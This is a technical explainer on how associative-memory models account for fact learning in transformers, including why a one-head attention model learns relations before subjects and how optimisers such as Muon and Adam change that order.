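# How associative memory models explain the learning of facts and hallucination in language models

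## How can an associative memory stand for a language model that stores facts?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions without consulting a document. When a model outputs 1732 as George Washington's year of birth, the answer comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same models also output wrong years, just as fluently. Researchers want to know how facts get into the weights and why recall sometimes fails. This is hard to study in a commercial model because it has billions of weights, and nobody can say exactly which facts its training text contained or how often.

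An associative memory is a matrix or small network that returns a stored vector when it receives the matching input vector. The idea predates language models by decades. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) compares the modern version with the correlation-matrix memories that Anderson and Kohonen described in 1972. Some researchers now use an associative memory to stand for one component of a language model, because it is small enough for them to work out on paper what it will store, in what order, and what happens to the old contents when more is added.

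### Tokens, loss and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 nats if it was one half, and about 6.7 nats if it was 1 in 800. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

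Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that add to them. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as gathering information from some of the positions up to the current one and writing the result to the current position. The head's key-query matrix gives each of those positions a score, which sets how much the head takes from it. Its output-value matrix transforms this information before the head adds it to the current position's vector.

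The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, multiplies the vector at each position separately by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

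Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, proposed interpreting a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories. In an associative memory, the key is the vector used to look up a fact, and the value is the vector for the answer the memory should return. "Key" has a different meaning in attention, where keys and queries determine which positions a head reads. From here on, "key" and "value" have their associative memory meanings, except in the names of the attention matrices.

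### A memory built from outer products

Suppose a single matrix has to store a list of pairs. Each input x has a key $e_x$, each possible answer y has a value $u_y$, and f(x) is the right answer for x. A linear associative memory is the matrix

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which gives a square table. To recall the answer for x, one multiplies W by $e_x$, takes the dot product of the result with every $u_y$, and picks the answer with the highest score. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use this rule. Multiplying out shows why it works:

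$$W e_x = \sum_{x'} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')} .$$

The output is a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the input key.

For example, a single matrix can store the facts that Paris is the capital of France, Tokyo of Japan and Cairo of Egypt. The keys are (1, 0, 0) for France, (0, 1, 0) for Japan and (0, 0, 1) for Egypt, and the values are (0, 1, 0) for Paris, (0, 0, 1) for Tokyo and (1, 0, 0) for Cairo. Adding the outer products of each value with its key gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by France's key gives (0, 1, 0), exactly the vector for Paris. The other two facts contribute nothing because the keys are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products with one another are zero.

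If Japan's key is instead tilted towards France's, to (0.6, 0.8, 0), it still has length 1, but its dot product with France's key is 0.6. The matrix's third row becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and France's key now returns (0, 1, 0.6), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo. This is interference, the change that storing one fact makes to the output for another fact with an overlapping key. Paris still has the higher score. But if the matrix holds Tokyo's outer product at double strength, as it might if Japan appeared more often in training, Tokyo's score on France's key rises to 1.2, above Paris's score of 1, and the memory returns the wrong capital.

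| Scores when France's key goes in | Paris | Tokyo | Cairo | Softmax probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal keys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| Japan's key overlaps by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 49% |
| Same overlap, Tokyo at double strength | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 39% |

Nobody writes such sums into a language model by hand, but gradient descent produces them. Bietti and colleagues proved that, with fixed embeddings and cross-entropy loss, training a matrix from any starting point adds a weighted sum of outer products to it. For a single training example the step is proportional to

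$$\Big(u_{f(x)} - \sum_y \hat p(y \mid x)\, u_y\Big)\, e_x^\top ,$$

where $\hat p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to answer y. Start the three-capital memory from a matrix of zeros, so that every answer has probability one third. A step on France then adds two thirds of Paris's value and subtracts one third each of Tokyo's and Cairo's, all multiplied by France's key. As the prediction improves, the bracket shrinks and learning on that fact slows down.

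The subtraction lets a trained matrix do better than the plain sum. Training on all three capitals would lower Tokyo's score on France's key until the overlap did little harm. Giorlandino and colleagues analysed the matrix that stores as many facts as possible and found that, unlike the plain sum, it lifts each right answer just above the best of its competitors. The correction for France, though, comes only from training examples about France. If training continues on Japan alone, each step again raises Tokyo's score on France's key, and there are no examples about France to lower it.

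Real models cannot avoid overlapping keys, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal vectors. For example, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 512 dimensions on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a population of 64,000 people. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of about 0.04. That overlap is harmless for one pair of facts, but the interference adds up over thousands. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, therefore count a fact as stored only when its right answer scores higher than every other answer, with interference included in the scores. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, found that a smaller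 embedding dimension lets a model store more facts per weight but makes them harder to learn, so training needs more examples.

Some researchers doubt that keys are arbitrary labels. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise which points of a large graph are neighbours, along with some routes through it. The models then found routes they had never seen in full. A lookup table would have to chain many lookups to do this, which should be extremely hard to learn. The learned embeddings instead reflected distances between points that never occurred together in training. If ordinary facts behave the same way, then keys carry meaning, and interference will depend on the structure of the subject matter. The evidence so far comes from symbolic graphs with a definite layout. The objection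 is much weaker for facts drawn at random, where one subject's answers give no clue to another's.

### A toy task with subjects, relations and answers

A fact in this literature consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. Nichani and colleagues built a synthetic recall task around such triples. The task has S subjects and R relations, and a fixed table assigns one answer to every subject-relation pair. To make a training sequence, they draw a subject and a relation, put the two tokens at random positions, fill the other positions with noise tokens, and add an end-of-sequence token. The model must predict the answer as the next token, so it has to learn both which tokens matter and the answers in the table.

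Two assumptions simplify the table. First, each pair has exactly one answer, which rules out relations such as "city in", where France would have many. Second, different relations have disjoint sets of answers, so no capital is also a president. Within one relation, different subjects may share an answer, and D is the largest number of possible answers that any relation has. If each of the R relations has D answers, reading the word "capital" cuts the candidates from RD to D, even before the model has learned anything about France. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which every pair has its own answer, so D equals S.

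The task leaves out nearly everything else about language. It has no grammar, word order carries no information, and a subject is always a single token. These omissions make the mathematics possible, but a result about the task is still a guess about language models until someone checks it on text.

### Invented biographies

Researchers usually connect associative memory models to text through biographies of invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced this kind of dataset in *Physics of Language Models* because, with internet data, it is hard to tell whether a model that can say where Abraham Lincoln was born learned the fact from a biography or saw that exact question in training. They invented 100,000 people with six attributes each and wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October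 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

Their main finding explains much of the later design. A model trained on a single fixed biography per person could reproduce the text, but after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) on questions about half of the people, it could answer hardly any about the other half. When the training biographies varied in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose sharply. The variation made the models attach the facts to the person's name instead of spreading them over the words of the whole text. It makes sense to call the name a key and the facts its values only when the model links them in this way.

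Zucchet and colleagues adapted the data to follow this kind of knowledge throughout training. The six attributes are birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute with the help of a language model. For each person, they used 20 of the 25 for training and 5 for evaluation, and the split varies between people. Each time a person appears in training, the program draws new templates and shuffles the six sentences, which allows about 46 billion different training biographies per person. In the default run of 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, the model trains on about 32 biographies of each of the 64,000 people.

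Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute's value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." Predicting "Shanghai" is therefore a recall task, and the researchers can measure knowledge at any point in training without asking the model questions. Their main measure, the attribute loss, is the cross-entropy summed over all the tokens of an attribute's value and averaged over the six attributes. They compute it on sentences that the model has never seen about that person, so reciting a memorised sentence doesn't help. The model has seen all 25 templates with other people's names, however, which makes the test easier than one with new templates.

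In the toy task's terms, S is 64,000 and R is 6. The data does not match the toy task exactly, because names and answers span several tokens, and because birthplace and current location use the same list of 800 cities, so their answer sets are not disjoint.

To interpret the attribute loss, Zucchet and colleagues compare it with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the lowest loss a model can reach if it has learned how often each answer occurs but nothing about individual people. Since they draw the answers uniformly, the best such a model can do is assign equal probability to every possible value, which gives a loss equal to the logarithm of the number of values.

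| Attribute | Possible values | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | about 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

A model with a loss of 6.78 nats is on average as uncertain as if it were guessing uniformly among roughly 880 options. Any lower loss requires information about particular people, but we can't tell from the average which information the model has learned. A model that had learned only every person's major would have a loss of about 6.0, and the birth date alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total.

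### Three predictions

The toy models predict an order of learning. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model learns the relation's part of the answer first when it is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on many more subjects than relations. For a while, its output depends only on the relation, so a prompt about the capital of France yields the capital of a random country. They call this stage hallucination. During this stage, the loss should stay on a plateau at log D. The corresponding level for the biographies is 6.78 nats. The order depends on the training method, since Li and colleagues showed that an idealised version of Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, can reverse it for some choices of embeddings.

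The theory allows facts to be stored in attention, in feed-forward layers or in both. Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear memory that receives the sum of two keys can only return the sum of their two outputs, so it has no separate entry for the pair of "France" and "capital". Attention can still find the answer because its output-value matrix maps "France" to all the answers about France, and "capital" to all the capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sets, so it gets the highest score. A feed-forward layer is nonlinear and can treat the pair as a single key. Nichani and colleagues proved that either arrangement recalls every fact if it has enough weights.

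The associative memory model also predicts that learning new facts can damage recall of old ones. Both are stored in the same matrix, so if training no longer includes the old facts, interference can make their keys retrieve the wrong answers, as France's key came to retrieve Tokyo in the example. The harm should grow with the number of new facts and with the overlap between their keys and the old ones. However, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports transformers whose recall of old facts collapsed during training on new facts and then partly recovered as that training continued, even though no old fact was repeated.

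## Why does a toy transformer learn the relation before the subject?

The prediction that a model learns the relation before the subject rests on Nichani and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a very small transformer. Li and colleagues later reduced the training of the same model to four short equations, which we can use to calculate how long each part of a fact takes to learn.

### A transformer with one attention head

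The model has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. An ordinary head passes its attention scores through a softmax. Nichani and colleagues left this softmax out, which makes the attention linear, and kept only the final softmax that turns answer scores into probabilities. They also merged the head's output and value matrices into one matrix, $W_{OV}$, and its key and query matrices into another, $W_{KQ}$. If the rows of X are the embeddings of the T tokens in a sequence, and $x_T$ is the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, the head outputs

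$$F(X) = W_{OV}\, X^\top X\, W_{KQ}\, x_T .$$

The embeddings are fixed and orthogonal, so no token's key overlaps with another's. This leaves each token z with two kinds of weight. Its attention weight g(z) comes from $W_{KQ}$ and sets how strongly the head reads the token. Its memory weights m(a, z) come from $W_{OV}$, one for each answer a, and set how much the token adds to that answer's score. The total score of an answer is

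$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(z_t)\, m(a, z_t).$$

Here, the associative memory is $W_{OV}$, and its keys are single tokens. If a sequence contains "France" and "capital", the score of Paris is g(France) times m(Paris, France), plus g(capital) times m(Paris, capital), plus the noise tokens' contributions. In a trained model, Paris is the only answer whose score both tokens raise.

Merging the matrices is a simplification that can affect training. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), which also uses a merged key-query matrix, cites earlier work on linear attention in which merged and separate matrices followed markedly different paths during training.

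### The convergence and sequential learning theorems

Nichani and colleagues trained this model by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a subject s that appears in a fraction 1/S of the sequences, the memory weights change at the rate

$$\frac{d\,m(a,s)}{dt} = \frac{g(s)}{S}\,\big(p^*(a \mid s) - \hat p(a \mid s)\big).$$

Here $p^*(a \mid s)$ is how often a is the right answer when s appears, and $\hat p(a \mid s)$ is the average probability the model gives to a in those sequences. The attention weight g(s) grows by the same differences, each multiplied by m(a, s) and added up over the answers. The rule for relations is the same, with 1/R in place of 1/S.

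At the start, every memory weight equals a small number α, and every attention weight equals α times the square root of one more than the total number of answers. With this "balanced" start, the square of each token's attention weight exceeds the sum of the squares of its memory weights by α². Gradient flow keeps this difference constant, so an attention weight never falls below α, and the model cannot permanently ignore a token it will need later.

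They proved that the loss converges to zero from this start. The proof depends on each relation having its own set of answers. Any wrong answer to a question about France's capital is then either not a capital or not a fact about France. In the first case, training on "capital" keeps pushing that answer's score down, and in the second, training on "France" does. The push stops only when the wrong answer's probability has gone to zero, so training in this model cannot get stuck at the relation-only stage.

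A second theorem, on sequential learning, adds three assumptions. All subject-relation pairs are equally likely, the number of subjects S is at least $8R\sqrt{2D}$, and the number of different noise tokens is at least $4R\sqrt{2D}$ times the sequence length T. Then, for any tolerance ε, there are a starting scale α and a time T* with two properties. Up to T*, the weights of all subjects and noise tokens stay below $\sqrt{\alpha}$. At some moment before T*, the model's probabilities also come close to the relation-only prediction $p^*(a \mid r)$, which is how often a is the right answer when relation r appears:

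$$\sum_a \big(p^*(a \mid r) - \hat p(a \mid z_{1:T})\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

This holds for every sequence $z_{1:T}$ that contains r, whatever the subject, and it is the stage that Nichani and colleagues call hallucination.

The theorem guarantees that the model passes close to the relation-only prediction, but it gives no minimum for how long the model stays there. The proof also requires a very small starting scale, α. With 4 relations, 32 answers in all and a tolerance of 0.1, α would have to be less than e to the power of minus eight million, whereas the weights in the experiment started at 0.00001. Both theorems use the exact gradient, averaged over every possible sequence, and Vural and colleagues point out that analyses of this kind do not show how many training examples a model needs.

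### The plateau in the loss curves

The experiment is better evidence that the stage occurs at ordinary scales. Nichani and colleagues trained the linear model on 16 subjects and 4 relations. Each relation had 8 possible answers, for a total of 32. To follow what the model had learned, they tracked two further losses. Under the relation-only loss, a prediction is correct if it fits the relation, so any capital is correct when the question asks for a capital. Under the subject-only loss, a prediction is correct if it is any fact about the right subject. The loss curves showed three stages. If the answers are evenly spread, the losses in each stage should be as follows.

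| Stage | Total loss (nats) | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | log 32 = 3.47 | log 4 = 1.39 | log 8 = 2.08 | 3% |
| Plateau | log 8 = 2.08 | 0 | log 8 = 2.08 | 12.5% |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The total loss stalled near 2.08 before it fell to zero, as predicted. At that plateau, the model had learned everything it could from the relation and almost nothing from the subject. Its probability for the right answer had quadrupled only because it had ruled out the 24 answers of the wrong type.

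This run does not meet the condition of the sequential learning theorem. With R = 4 and D = 8, the condition requires $8R\sqrt{2D} = 128$ subjects, and the run had 16. The condition is therefore sufficient for a plateau but far from necessary. Larger datasets can easily meet it. The invented biographies of Zucchet and colleagues have 6 attributes and at most 74,400 possible birth dates, so the condition would require about 18,500 people, and the dataset has 64,000.

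Nichani and colleagues also trained an attention head with softmax restored and with random embeddings in place of orthogonal ones. The theorems do not cover this model, but it also learned the relation before the subject. Its relation-only loss dropped to zero while its subject-only loss was still far from zero, and the total loss fell only later. The plateau therefore does not depend on linear attention or orthogonal embeddings, although one small run cannot show how general it is.

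### How the accuracy splits into two parts

The equations of Li and colleagues help explain why the model learns the subject late, which neither the theorems nor the curves show. In their variant of the task, where D equals S, one can picture the answers as a table with a row for each of the S subjects and a column for each of the R relations.

The task treats all subjects alike and all relations alike. Li and colleagues showed that if training starts from weights with the same symmetry, gradient flow preserves it. Four numbers are then enough to describe the model's accuracy: a memory weight $m_S$ and an attention weight $g_S$ shared by all subjects, and $m_R$ and $g_R$ shared by all relations. The subject token adds the same bonus to every answer in its row, and the relation token adds another to every answer in its column:

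$$x_S = \frac{m_S\, g_S}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad x_R = \frac{m_R\, g_R}{\sqrt{S}} .$$

The square roots appear because $m_S$ is the length of the vector that a subject stores, and this length is spread over R answers. A relation's vector is spread over S answers. Only the right answer gets both bonuses. Noise tokens add the same amount to every answer, so they don't affect the probabilities.

Since the scores are sums of a row bonus and a column bonus, the softmax splits into a product. The probability of the right answer is $P_S \times P_R$, where

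$$P_S = \frac{e^{x_S}}{S - 1 + e^{x_S}}, \qquad P_R = \frac{e^{x_R}}{R - 1 + e^{x_R}} .$$

$P_S$ is the probability of choosing the right row, and $P_R$ is the probability of choosing the right column. When both bonuses are zero, these are $1/S$ and $1/R$, as in a blind guess. The loss is $-\log(P_S P_R)$, which is the sum of a subject part, $-\log P_S$, and a relation part, $-\log P_R$. If $P_R$ reaches 1 while $P_S$ is still about $1/S$, the loss is about $\log S$, which corresponds to the plateau at $\log D$ in this version of the task.

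Under gradient flow, the four weights obey

$$\frac{dm_S}{dt} = \frac{(1-P_S)\, g_S}{(S-1)\sqrt{R}}, \qquad \frac{dg_S}{dt} = \frac{(1-P_S)\, m_S}{S\sqrt{R}},$$

$$\frac{dm_R}{dt} = \frac{(1-P_R)\, g_R}{(R-1)\sqrt{S}}, \qquad \frac{dg_R}{dt} = \frac{(1-P_R)\, m_R}{R\sqrt{S}} .$$

The subject equations contain no relation weights, and vice versa, so the model does not need to learn the relation before it can start on the subject. In these equations, it starts learning both at the same time, and neither helps or slows the other, but it finishes learning the relation first.

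### A slow start and a sudden rise

The memory weight $m_S$ and the attention weight $g_S$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other. $m_S$ can grow only if the head already attends to the subject token, and $g_S$ can grow only if the memory already returns something useful for that token. Both therefore grow slowly when they are tiny, and neither would ever change if both were exactly zero. That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

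Near the saddle, the error $1-P_S$ hardly changes, so the subject weights grow exponentially. Take 64 subjects and 16 relations, with all four weights starting at 0.01. Each subject weight then doubles about every 179 units of time, where time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. After five doublings, both subject weights are 0.32 and the bonus $x_S$ is 0.026. This makes an answer about the right subject only 2.6% more likely relative to the others, which is too small a change to see in the loss. After three more doublings, the bonus is 1.6 and the answer is about 5 times as likely relative to the others. One more doubling would make it about 700 times as likely.

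The weights grow steadily on this scale throughout, even while the loss looks flat. It stays that way for so long and then falls abruptly because the probabilities depend exponentially on the product of two growing weights.

Halving the starting weights adds one doubling time, so the wait grows with the logarithm of one over the initial size. The same logarithmic law appears in *Focus and Dilution* (2026) for a different attention model, in which training moves from one saddle to the next. That model has separate query and key matrices, which stay near their initial size throughout the first stage while other weights grow. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) describes a similar product of weights, also with a sharp transition, in a model that must learn which token to attend to. Its loss surface curves most sharply in the middle of the transition, so this stage can limit the learning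 rate.

### Why the subject weights grow more slowly

At the start of training, the subject weights grow at a rate of about $1/(S\sqrt{R})$ and the relation weights at about $1/(R\sqrt{S})$. Two opposing effects contribute to these rates.

Frequency has the larger effect. Every sequence contains one subject and one relation, but a particular subject appears in one sequence out of S, and a particular relation in one out of R. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the word "capital" appears four times as often as "France", so its weights get four times as many updates.

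The smaller effect slows the relation weights, because a relation's answers are more widely spread. An update for "capital" concerns S different capitals, whereas one for "France" concerns only the R answers about France. This weakens the relation's signal by a factor of $\sqrt{S/R}$, which is 2 here. Since the relation has a fourfold advantage in frequency, its weights still grow about twice as fast. In general, the advantage is $(S/R)/\sqrt{S/R} = \sqrt{S/R}$.

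Gradient flow learns relations first because there are far fewer of them than subjects, as is usually the case for facts about people or countries. The equations stay the same if one swaps S with R, so gradient flow would learn the subjects first in a world with few subjects and many relations.

The same reasoning explains why Nichani and colleagues saw a plateau with only 16 subjects. If each relation has D evenly spread answers, the early growth rates are

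$$\text{relation: } \frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{RD}}, \qquad \text{subject: } \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{D-1}{RD}} .$$

For 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers, this gives about 0.077 for the relation weights and 0.029 for the subject weights, so the relation weights grow 2.6 times as fast. The proof of the sequential learning theorem replaces the actual subject rate with an upper limit of 2/S, which is 0.125 here. That limit is above the relation rate, so it doesn't rule out the subject weights growing faster, although their actual rate never comes near it. The theorem requires many more subjects than necessary because this limit is so loose.

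### How long each part takes

Li and colleagues solved the equations for the time at which each part reaches a given accuracy. Let $T_S$ be the time at which $P_S$ reaches $1-\delta$, where the error δ is at most one half, and let $w_0$ be the sum of the initial memory weight and attention weight. Both initial weights are positive, less than 1, and the same for subjects as for relations, so any difference in timing comes from the data. Up to constant factors,

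$$T_S \simeq \sqrt{SR(S-1)}\left\{\log\frac{\sqrt{R}\,\log(S-1)}{w_0} + \frac{1/\delta - 1}{\log[(1/\delta - 1)(S-1)]}\right\}.$$

The first term in the braces is the time the weights take to grow from almost nothing, and the second is the time needed to remove the remaining errors. The formula for the relation time $T_R$ is the same with S and R exchanged. The logarithms differ little between the two formulas, so the ratio $T_S/T_R$ is close to $\sqrt{(S-1)/(R-1)}$, or about $\sqrt{S/R}$.

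For 64 subjects and 16 relations, $\sqrt{S/R}$ is 2, and Li and colleagues found a ratio of about 2 when they simulated this case. Solving the four equations with all weights starting at 0.01 gives these times.

| Accuracy of the part | Relation learned at time | Subject learned at time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 840 | 1,590 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,830 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,880 | 3,310 | 1.8 |
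| 99.9% | 8,200 | 14,500 | 1.8 |

A ratio of 2 is enough to produce a distinct stage because each part rises so suddenly. At time 1,000, the model picks the right relation with 90% probability, but its probability of picking the right subject is 1.7%, against 1.6% for a blind guess. The probability for the subject is still below 3% at time 1,300 and reaches 90% by time 1,830. A typical wrong answer during the plateau is therefore a fact of the right type about one of the other 63 subjects, chosen almost evenly.

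An answer can rank first even when its probability is low. In the symmetric equations, the right answer has a slight lead as soon as both bonuses are above zero. Always choosing the top-scoring answer would then give the right one even on the plateau, while sampling from the probabilities would usually give a wrong one. Such a small lead is unlikely to survive interference between overlapping keys or the noise of training on random batches, so the difference between the two methods probably matters less outside the idealised model.

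Adding subjects lengthens the whole process. At fixed $R$, the factor $\sqrt{SR(S-1)}$ is almost exactly $S\sqrt{R}$, so the time to learn the subjects grows nearly in proportion to their number.

| Subjects (with 16 relations) | Subject time factor $\sqrt{SR(S-1)}$ | Relation time factor $\sqrt{SR(R-1)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 254 | 124 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 1,022 | 248 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 4,094 | 496 | 8.3 |

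With 16 times as many subjects, each subject appears a sixteenth as often and takes about 16 times as long to learn. The relations take only four times as long, and they take longer only because each new subject adds a new answer for every relation. If D stayed fixed as subjects were added, as it can in the task of Nichani and colleagues, the early growth rate of the relation weights would not change. The ratio of subject learning time to relation learning time would then grow in proportion to S instead of its square root. A dataset with tens of thousands of people and a handful of attributes should therefore produce a long plateau.

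Li and colleagues checked the square-root law by simulating the equations with S and R each between 4 and 1,024 and measuring the time to 90% accuracy. The ratio followed $\sqrt{S/R}$ closely, even when there were fewer subjects than relations. They then trained the attention layer itself by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps, with 128 random sequences per step and without the symmetric start. The ratio changed with S and R in the same way, which suggests that the symmetry makes the algebra possible but does not cause the effect.

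The task draws every subject equally often, so all subjects share the same weights and the model learns them all at the same moment. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry, since some subjects appear thousands of times as often as others. The factor 1/S in the subject equations reflects how often a subject appears, so a real model would probably leave the plateau for well-known subjects first. Whether the plateau occurs, and how long it lasts, also depends on the optimiser, because methods such as Muon and Adam rescale the gradients that produce the gap.

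### Why the last errors take longest

Once a part is mostly learned, the factor $1-P_S$ or $1-P_R$ slows further learning. When the model gives the right subject a probability of 99%, the error is 0.01, and the weights grow at a hundredth of the speed that the same weights would have with an error near 1. This shrinking of the gradient as the probability approaches 1 is called softmax saturation. The softmax can reach a probability of 1 only if the bonus becomes infinite.

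To cut a small error to a tenth, the bonus has to rise by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The error drives this rise, so the bonus grows more slowly as the error shrinks, and each further tenfold cut takes nearly ten times as long as the one before. The second term in the formula for $T_S$ describes this slowdown and grows almost in proportion to 1/δ. In the example with 64 subjects, going from 90% to 99% on the subject part takes about 1,500 units of time. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 11,000, more than three times as long as all the training up to that point.

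When the accuracy target is modest, the wait near the saddle takes up most of the training time, and its length depends on the initial weights. With a strict target, most of the time goes to saturation instead, and the initial weights hardly matter. Li and colleagues saw this change both in the simulated equations and in the attention layer trained by stochastic gradient descent.

Learning is therefore slow at the beginning and at the end for different reasons. On the plateau, the subject error is almost as large as it can be, but the weights that should correct it are small. Near the end, those weights are large, and learning is slow because little error remains.

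## Does the learning order depend on the optimiser and the simplifying assumptions?

Gradient flow learns relations before subjects because a relation's weights receive larger updates. But developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam or, more recently, Muon. If the rescaling evens out the updates, the plateau could shrink or disappear. Li and colleagues worked out how each optimiser trains the same one-head model, still assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

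### Muon makes the updates equally strong

Any matrix is a sum of outer products in mutually orthogonal directions, each multiplied by a positive number, called a singular value, that gives its strength. Muon averages the recent gradients of a weight matrix and then sets every non-zero singular value of the result to 1, or close to it. If the averaged gradient is $M = U \Sigma V^\top$, where Σ holds the singular values, the update is $UV^\top$. The directions stay the same, but a strong pattern in the gradient moves the weights no further than a weak one.

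In the example with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the gradient of the memory matrix $W_{OV}$ has 63 singular values for subjects and 15 for relations. Each group has one fewer than its number of tokens because the last direction would raise every answer equally. At the start of training, the subject values are proportional to $1/(S\sqrt{R})$, or 1/256, and the relation values to $1/(R\sqrt{S})$, or 1/128. Muon sets them all to 1, so the relation values are no longer twice as large and the memory weights $m_S$ and $m_R$ grow at the same speed.

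The gradient of the key-query matrix has only one singular value, so Muon can only rescale it. At first, the attention weight for relations therefore still grows $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as fast as the weight for subjects. This advantage cancels out because a relation's memory is spread over S answers and a subject's over only R. Both bonuses start to grow as $t^2/\sqrt{2SR}$, where t is time. The subject part still takes slightly longer because it has to outweigh 63 wrong subjects, while the relation part has to outweigh only 15 wrong relations.

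Li and colleagues proved that the ratio of subject learning time to relation learning time is about $\sqrt{\log(S-1)/\log(R-1)}$ for a moderate accuracy target and approaches 1 for a strict one. Solving their equations with all weights starting at 0.01 gives these times.

| Accuracy of the part | Relation learned at time | Subject learned at time | Ratio under idealised Muon | Ratio under gradient flow |
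|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 15.7 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 19.1 | 19.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 21.7 | 21.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The times under Muon cannot be compared directly with those under gradient flow, because the updates have different sizes. But the table also shows that Muon avoids most of the slowdown from softmax saturation. Under gradient flow, the subject part takes about eight times as long to reach 99.9% as to reach 90%. Under idealised Muon, it takes only about a third longer to reach 99.9% than 90%, because the updates do not shrink with the error.

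### Adam's result depends on the embeddings

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Li and colleagues idealised this as sign gradient flow, in which each weight goes up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and all weights with a non-zero gradient move at the same speed. Because this rule treats every matrix entry separately, the result depends on the coordinates of the embeddings.

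A one-hot embedding has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In a Hadamard embedding, all entries have the same size and differ only in sign, as in (½, ½, −½, −½). Both kinds are orthogonal, and a rotation turns one into the other. If the starting weights are rotated too, gradient flow and idealised Muon make the same predictions with either kind, but the predictions of sign gradient flow differ between the two.

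The attention weights show why. With one-hot embeddings, each subject has its own entry in the key-query matrix, and all these entries move at full speed. With Hadamard embeddings, the subjects' gradients add up in one shared entry and cancel in the others, so only the shared entry moves. Each subject gets $1/\sqrt{S}$ of that movement, which is one eighth for 64 subjects.

Subjects, relations and answers can each have either kind of embedding, which makes eight combinations. Three of them cover the range of outcomes. The last column gives the ratio for 64 subjects and 16 relations at 50% accuracy, with negligible initial weights.

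| Subject embeddings | Relation embeddings | Answer embeddings | Subject time ÷ relation time, ignoring logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | One-hot | One-hot | 1 | 1.2 |
| Hadamard | One-hot | Hadamard | $\sqrt{R}$ | 4.9 |
| One-hot | Hadamard | Hadamard | $1/\sqrt{S}$ | 0.15 |

The first combination produces almost no separation, and the second produces a longer separation than gradient flow does. In the third, the model learns the subject first. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would give a random fact about France.

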